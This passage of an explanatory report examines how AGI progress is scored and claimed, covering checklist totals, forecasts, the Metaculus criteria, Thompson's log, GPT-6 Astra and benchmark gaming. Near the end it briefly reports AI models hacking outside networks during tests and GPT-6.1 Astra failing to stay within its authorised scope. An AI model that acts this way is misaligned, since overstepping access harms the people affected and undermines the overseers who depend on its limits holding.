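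Later results make this argument much weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. For the match to hold, Astra would also need about 95% on Fourati's measure. Even with full marks in the nine other domains, it would need about 6 of the 10 points for memory storage to reach that score. With none of those points, it could score at most about 38%.

Nobody can calculate Astra's total on Fourati's measure without its ten domain scores. Astra seems unlikely to earn six points for memory storage, though, because that requires remembering things from one session to the next, and Forrester found that Astra's learning lasted only one session. If Astra doesn't earn those points, scores on the two measures have diverged widely.

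The earlier similarity was probably a coincidence. A system can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without long-term memory, the domain that lowers GPT-5's total most. Fourati also compared each model's total with a different test, and he had many to choose from. GPT-5.1's scores on his own set of 17 tests ranged from 1% to 94%, so many different totals could have a close match.

The same system can also score very differently on different hard tests. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini's Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 a week after scoring below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Someone could cite the first result to support a high checklist total or the second to support a middling one.

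Fourati's main argument, that abilities depend on one another, requires some evidence from outside the checklist. The match with ARC-AGI-2 isn't essential to it, and a single percentage that happens to be close is not enough evidence.

### Khoja's forecast for the AGI Score

Khoja and Hiscott went through the domains in which GPT-5 lost points and judged what kind of advance each would need. The smallest kind is ordinary research and engineering. The next is a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a "paradigm shift", on the scale of pretrained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They thought memory storage would need a standard breakthrough, and that nothing was likely to need a paradigm shift.

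| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacked | What Khoja and Hiscott expected it to need |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | A standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 6 | Ordinary engineering, for images and sound |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Ordinary engineering, for made-up facts |
| Visual processing | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 4 | Ordinary engineering, with more effort from companies |
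| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Ordinary engineering, mainly to improve perception |
| General knowledge | 1 | Not discussed |

Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Whether this happens depends largely on memory storage, because a model with full marks everywhere else would score 90% and would still need at least 6 of the 10 points for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues' forecast that a score of 100% was unlikely by October 2026 looks right for the same reason.

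A straight line through the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 95% in about August 2028, close to Khoja's 50% date. This doesn't support his forecast, because extending the line means assuming that gains will continue at the same rate, and GPT-5 already has nearly all the points for school subjects.

Some of the gaps were already closing in 2025. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test from Apple, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. People average 88.9%. Models would have reached that score by about June 2026 if they had kept improving at the same pace. On MindCube, which tests memory for locations, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%.

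There was less evidence for world modelling, the ability to understand how the physical world behaves. The best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott said they wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements, because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. That was a reasonable guess, but they had no upward trend on this test to support it.

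Later results fit their optimism about vision. Epoch AI assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, made deliberate mistakes and photographed the builds. Models then had to find the mistakes or explain the next step. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to Thompson.

Khoja and Hiscott also expected ordinary engineering to reduce how often models make up facts. They noted that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions on the SimpleQA test, while Claude models hallucinated much less often. Results from a different test, by the company Artificial Analysis, show how a developer can lower the rate.

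| Model | Correct answers | Share of the other questions with a made-up answer | Made-up answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |

Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly than Astra but more often declined to answer instead of guessing. This is good evidence that developers can reduce made-up answers without a breakthrough. Neither this test nor the one with IKEA furniture is part of the AGI Score, so the results don't show how many of the points GPT-5 missed a newer model would earn.

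Khoja's forecast specifies an outcome and a date but not who will score the model. Hendrycks and colleagues invite people to publish their own estimates, so one person could give a model 97% and another 93%. People who bet on the forecast should agree beforehand whose score will count.

### Why the Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events, asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general AI". A single system has to meet four criteria:

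- It can reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that judges mistake for people.
- It scores at least 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test, in which common sense shows which of two things a sentence refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
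- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to do things like explain its answer to an SAT question or describe its progress in the game.

A copy of the site from August 2025 shows a median date of April 2027. In a copy from July 2026, the median is August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters. Over those 11 months, the median moved 16 months later, even though AI scores were rising on many tests.

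The criteria help explain how both could happen. Models had done well on tests of some of these abilities long before. PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on WinoGrande in May 2023, after extra training for the task. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Solving more research mathematics brings a system no closer to meeting the remaining conditions. Someone has to test one system on all four criteria, including an old video game that companies have little commercial reason to care about. The SAT condition may be difficult to verify, because a developer who trains a model on much of the web may not know how many SAT exams were in the training data.

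These facts explain why better scores need not bring the date closer, but not why it moved later. Part of the change comes from the passage of time. Suppose in August 2025 the forecasters had given the event a 20% chance of happening by July 2026. If it hasn't happened by then, only the other 80% of the probability remains, and the new median is the date by which they had originally given the event a 60% chance. That date is later than the old median, so the forecast moves later even if nobody has learned anything else.

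How much of the 16 months this explains depends on the spread of the forecasts, which the medians alone don't show. Other explanations are conjecture. Forecasters may have decided that nobody would run the Atari test, or they may have become less optimistic about AI in general. 80,000 Hours has segments on capabilities that jumped and then flattened out, and on how inference scaling (letting a model do more computation before it answers) turned out to matter less than people had believed. Either could have changed some forecasters' minds. The group of forecasters may also have changed.

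Comparing these forecasts with forecasts for looser definitions of AGI would help explain why they moved later. If the forecasts for looser definitions moved later by a similar amount, general pessimism would be the more likely cause. If they didn't move, the cause would probably be the four criteria.

### Thompson's running percentage

Thompson's log is a longer series than the AGI Score, with dozens of entries, but he alone chooses every number. He defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average person and can act in the physical world.

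| Date | Thompson's percentage | Event he cites |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | Google's Transformer |
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's reasoning model o3 |
| November 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning, a Google method for learning after training |
| September 2026 | 99% | Helix 2.5, a robot system that worked in 30 unfamiliar homes |

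Thompson dates the log from 2020, so he probably chose the 2017 figure in hindsight. He explains each entry but uses no formula to decide how many points an event adds. For example, the video generator Sora added four points in February 2024, while GPT-6 Astra added none.

Thompson did attach some milestones to percentages, but he hasn't followed them consistently. A system was supposed to pass Wozniak's coffee test at around 80%. In September 2024 he raised the score from 76% to 81% because of o1, a language model with no body. That month he also credited a robot with making coffee in an unfamiliar house, yet his table of abilities marks the coffee test as failed in both 2024 and 2025. Two years after that increase, with the score at 99%, he wrote that Helix 2.5 had fulfilled the test "at scale", but its tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and it succeeded 56%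 of the time.

The end of the scale is also unclear. In notes from October and November 2026, Thompson says the last 1% depends on a robot assembling something like IKEA furniture, but his table already marks this as achieved in 2026. The table also includes taste as a basic human ability and lists no system that has it.

Thompson gave GPT-4 a score of 48% and o3 a score of 88%, and he considers o3 comparable to GPT-5. He objects that the AGI Score sets its standard at expert rather than average ability, relies on the disputed CHC theory and leaves out physical skills. His lower standard for mental abilities should make his percentages higher than the AGI Scores, but including physical skills should make them lower, so neither set of scores is a useful check on the other.

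In 2023, readers used the log to predict when it would reach 100%. Two of the predictions came from GPT-4.

| Prediction made | Method | Predicted date for 100% | Thompson's percentage at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial curve | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | Reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

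All four dates passed with the log below 100%. GPT-4's second prediction was the worst, despite six more months of data, because Thompson's percentage had risen quickly in the second half of 2023. The percentage rose by another 24 points in 2024, but by only 8 in 2025 and 3 in 2026, up to November. The slowdown could mean that robotics is harder than language, or that Thompson raised the percentage in smaller steps as it neared 100%. The readers had to predict how he would grade AI progress as much as the progress itself.

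## Reporting a score and judging a claim that the criteria are met

A checklist total can change with the grouping of the domains, the harness and the grader, so anyone who publishes a total should publish these details too. For GPT-5's AGI Score, they would look like this:

| Detail | GPT-5's AGI Score |
|---|---|
| Total | 57% |
| Sensitivity range | 47% to 69% when someone drops, merges or splits a domain |
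| Cognitive profile | Ten domain scores, from 0 of 10 for memory storage to 10 of 10 for mathematics |
| System and harness | GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, with search allowed for some items only |
| Test dates | Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the paper in October |
| List version | The October 2025 list, with ten domains and 47 items |
| Grader | The authors of the list |

A journalist with room for one sentence could write that GPT-5 scored 57% overall (47% to 69% with other groupings) and 0% on long-term memory storage.

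Reported scores need a date and version because published figures change. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft OpenAI gave journalists before the launch of GPT-6 Astra listed an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, while the public page listed 99.9%. ARC Prize obtained both scores, at different effort settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one. After the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back.

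Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of AI tests, behind Claude Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis's September 2026 announcement of version 4.3 of the index put Astra at 53, tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. The eight-point difference probably comes from the change of version, but a reader comparing the two scores might think Astra had got worse.

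### A total or a profile

A single number is easy to track, and people can bet on it, as with Khoja's forecast of an AGI Score above 95%. It's also easy to dispute if the list of abilities behind it is public. Fourati could recalculate GPT-5's score because Hendrycks and colleagues had published the component scores. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He gave no list of abilities, so nobody can check the figure or tell what makes up the missing 20 to 30%.

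A single number often loses its qualifications when people repeat it. ZDNet Korea ran the headline *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("Artificial general intelligence is coming in 2028") and mentioned only in the last paragraph that Khoja gave this even odds. The total can also mislead people who read it correctly, because a system could score 90% and still lack memory storage, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn.

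The profile that Burnell and colleagues propose would make that weakness obvious. They expect a system that scores below the human median in any of their ten faculties to struggle in some real situations, and one that scores above the median in all ten to do well in many such situations.

If people's scores in each pair of faculties correlated at 0.6, roughly the figure for the broad abilities in CHC theory, only about 13% of people would score above the median in all ten faculties. Describing a system that does so as "average" would therefore underestimate it.

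A profile is also harder to track than a total, because some of the ten scores may rise while others fall. It makes sense to publish both, with the lowest domain score beside the total. As Burnell and colleagues point out, neither the profile nor the total can replace a test of the job itself. A company that wants an AI to handle refunds, for example, should test it on refunds.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

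Brockman told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era" when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He later told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI didn't make this a formal claim in its launch materials.

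Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, according to The Next Web (2026).

Huang benefits when people believe that his chips produced AGI, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false. The more serious problem is that he gave no definition or further evidence, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out. He had also declared AGI achieved in March, as Kahn reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). His standard then was an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. If AGI arrived by that standard in March, it can't have arrived again with Astra unless he changed the standard.

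On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Since neither man had specified a test, the society compared the public evidence on Astra with tests researchers had proposed since Turing, including the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and DeepMind's levels of AGI.

According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society separates direct results for Astra from estimates and from the results of earlier systems, and notes where it found no comparable evidence. It concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI.

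| Test or achievement | Evidence in the comparison | What it establishes about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | A direct result |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | A direct result, from OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0, on operating a computer | 72.6% | A direct result, from OpenAI |
| AutomationBench, on office workflows | 41.4% | A direct result, from OpenAI |
| Imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models | Nothing directly |
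| Lovelace Test, on creating something the designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models | Nothing directly |
| Proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics | The work of a stronger, internal OpenAI model | Only that Astra helped to formalise and verify it |

Nobody has agreed what score an AGI should get on FrontierMath or OSWorld, so someone has to set a pass mark before direct results on these benchmarks can be sorted into "met" and "unmet".

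The AGI Society was right to keep the Navier–Stokes proof separate. A claim that one system is general must be based on that system's own results. Otherwise, a company could combine the best results of several models and call the combination an "AGI".

Results from earlier GPT models are more relevant, because a new model can usually do what the previous one did. But Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support and of reasoning over long documents. Astra would probably pass an imitation game that GPT-4.5 passed, but a tester could easily run one to check.

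A pass on the Lovelace Test might tell us more about the limits of researchers' understanding than about the system's creativity, because researchers can't trace how a large neural network produces most of its output.

The society also doesn't say which harness was used when it reports that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize got that figure with the Provider Adapter, in the run that scored 98.6%. A reader could easily assume it came from the Standard harness run, which scored 62.7%.

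Even a complete table would not settle the question, because the tests have different goals. For example, the society's list includes driving and robotics, which DeepMind's levels don't require. The society acknowledges that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. The evidence justifies its conclusion that the claim is unproven, but would not justify concluding that Astra is not AGI.

### How the list decides the verdict

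Some people think AGI arrived well before Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from skill, so a model could be general and still do most things badly.

Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage set a far higher standard. They proposed ten difficult tasks and said success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of them, and that he'd like to see Astra try.

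Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. He also objects that Marcus had already helped develop a different definition, used for the AGI Score. Like Huang, Marcus has used more than one standard.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a relevant test, GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, but it left the results out of Astra's launch materials, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of the test. A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra met the charter's definition, since GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs.

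| Standard | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas's open-ended range of tasks | Met, as it was by much earlier models |
| Forrester's first stage | Met, but only just |
| ARC Prize's definition, learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra meets it |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown |

The verdict can also depend on how untested items are counted. Suppose a system must pass eight of the ten items on a list. It passes six and fails one, and nobody has tested the other three.

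| Treatment of the three untested items | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 10 | Not met |
| Leave them out and require 80% of the rest | 6 of 7, or 86% | Met |
| Count them as passes because an earlier model passed them | 9 of 10 | Met |
| Give the range | 6 to 9 of 10 | Undecided |

Only the range assumes nothing about the missing tests. It also shows that finding out whether the system can pass at least two of the three would settle the matter.

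### Scores as triggers

Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once it reached AGI, which the contract reportedly tied to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. Tech Trenches reports that the companies removed the AGI condition on 27 April 2026 and agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress.

If the trigger had been met under the old terms, OpenAI would have saved money and Microsoft would have lost it, so neither was a neutral judge. Profit is harder to inflate than a test score, but it's a poor warning of danger because a company can have a dangerous system that it doesn't sell. Tech Trenches points to the 129 days between the new contract and Brockman's remark about the "AGI era". But by then declaring AGI could no longer stop the payments, so the old incentive doesn't explain it.

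A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been a false alarm for anyone who had planned to treat it as proof of AGI. In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, Semafor presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn when true AGI arrived. Astra reached 99.9% five months later. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, and says it had made clear from the start that a near-perfect score would not be proof.

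A trigger based on general intelligence can also miss real dangers. Before Astra's launch, AI models had hacked into outside networks during routine tests, according to Live Science. A company that waited for AGI before securing its tests would have acted too late. OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within scope depends on what a system tends to do, which a list of abilities doesn't measure. Burnell and colleagues call for separate tests of such tendencies.

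OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a better model for a trigger. A system reaches it if it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended targets largely by itself. When OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed this threshold, it restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. The ability, the harm and the response were closely related, and nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI. The weakness is that OpenAI both set the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it.

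### Training towards the list

If a score can bring customers or investment, developers have a reason to work on the items that raise it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant.

OpenAI worried that Astra's cybersecurity results might reflect exposure to old software vulnerabilities, so it built a new version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra still did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra hadn't just memorised old attacks, although OpenAI wrote and ran the new test.

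Developers can also raise a score without any training. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute Astra's changing figures to "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test with small changes to the prompts, software or computing power and looks for the highest score. Suppose a system averages 80% and its results typically vary by 2 points from run to run. The best of ten runs will average about 83%, even if none of the changes helps.

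According to Live Science, Astra did 10% to 20% better than GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised tests in OpenAI's data but no better on the Artificial Analysis index. Training towards the tests could produce this pattern, but so could a real improvement in abilities that make up only a small part of the index. After the developer has finished training, a tester could help distinguish these explanations by choosing new tasks that need the same abilities as the specialised tests and checking whether the gain is similar.

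### Checks for a published score

1. What is the lowest domain score? If the publisher gives only a total, ask for the profile.
2. Whose definition of AGI is it, and did they choose the list before seeing the system's results?
3. Do all the results come from one system with one harness? If not, which ones differ?
4. How many items are untested? Calculate the total with all of them passed and again with all of them failed.
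5. How much does the total change when you drop or merge a domain?
6. Who graded the answers, and do they gain anything from a high or low score?
7. Does the improvement also appear on tasks that the developer couldn't have trained for?
8. If someone wants to act on the score, which item measures the harm or benefit they care about?
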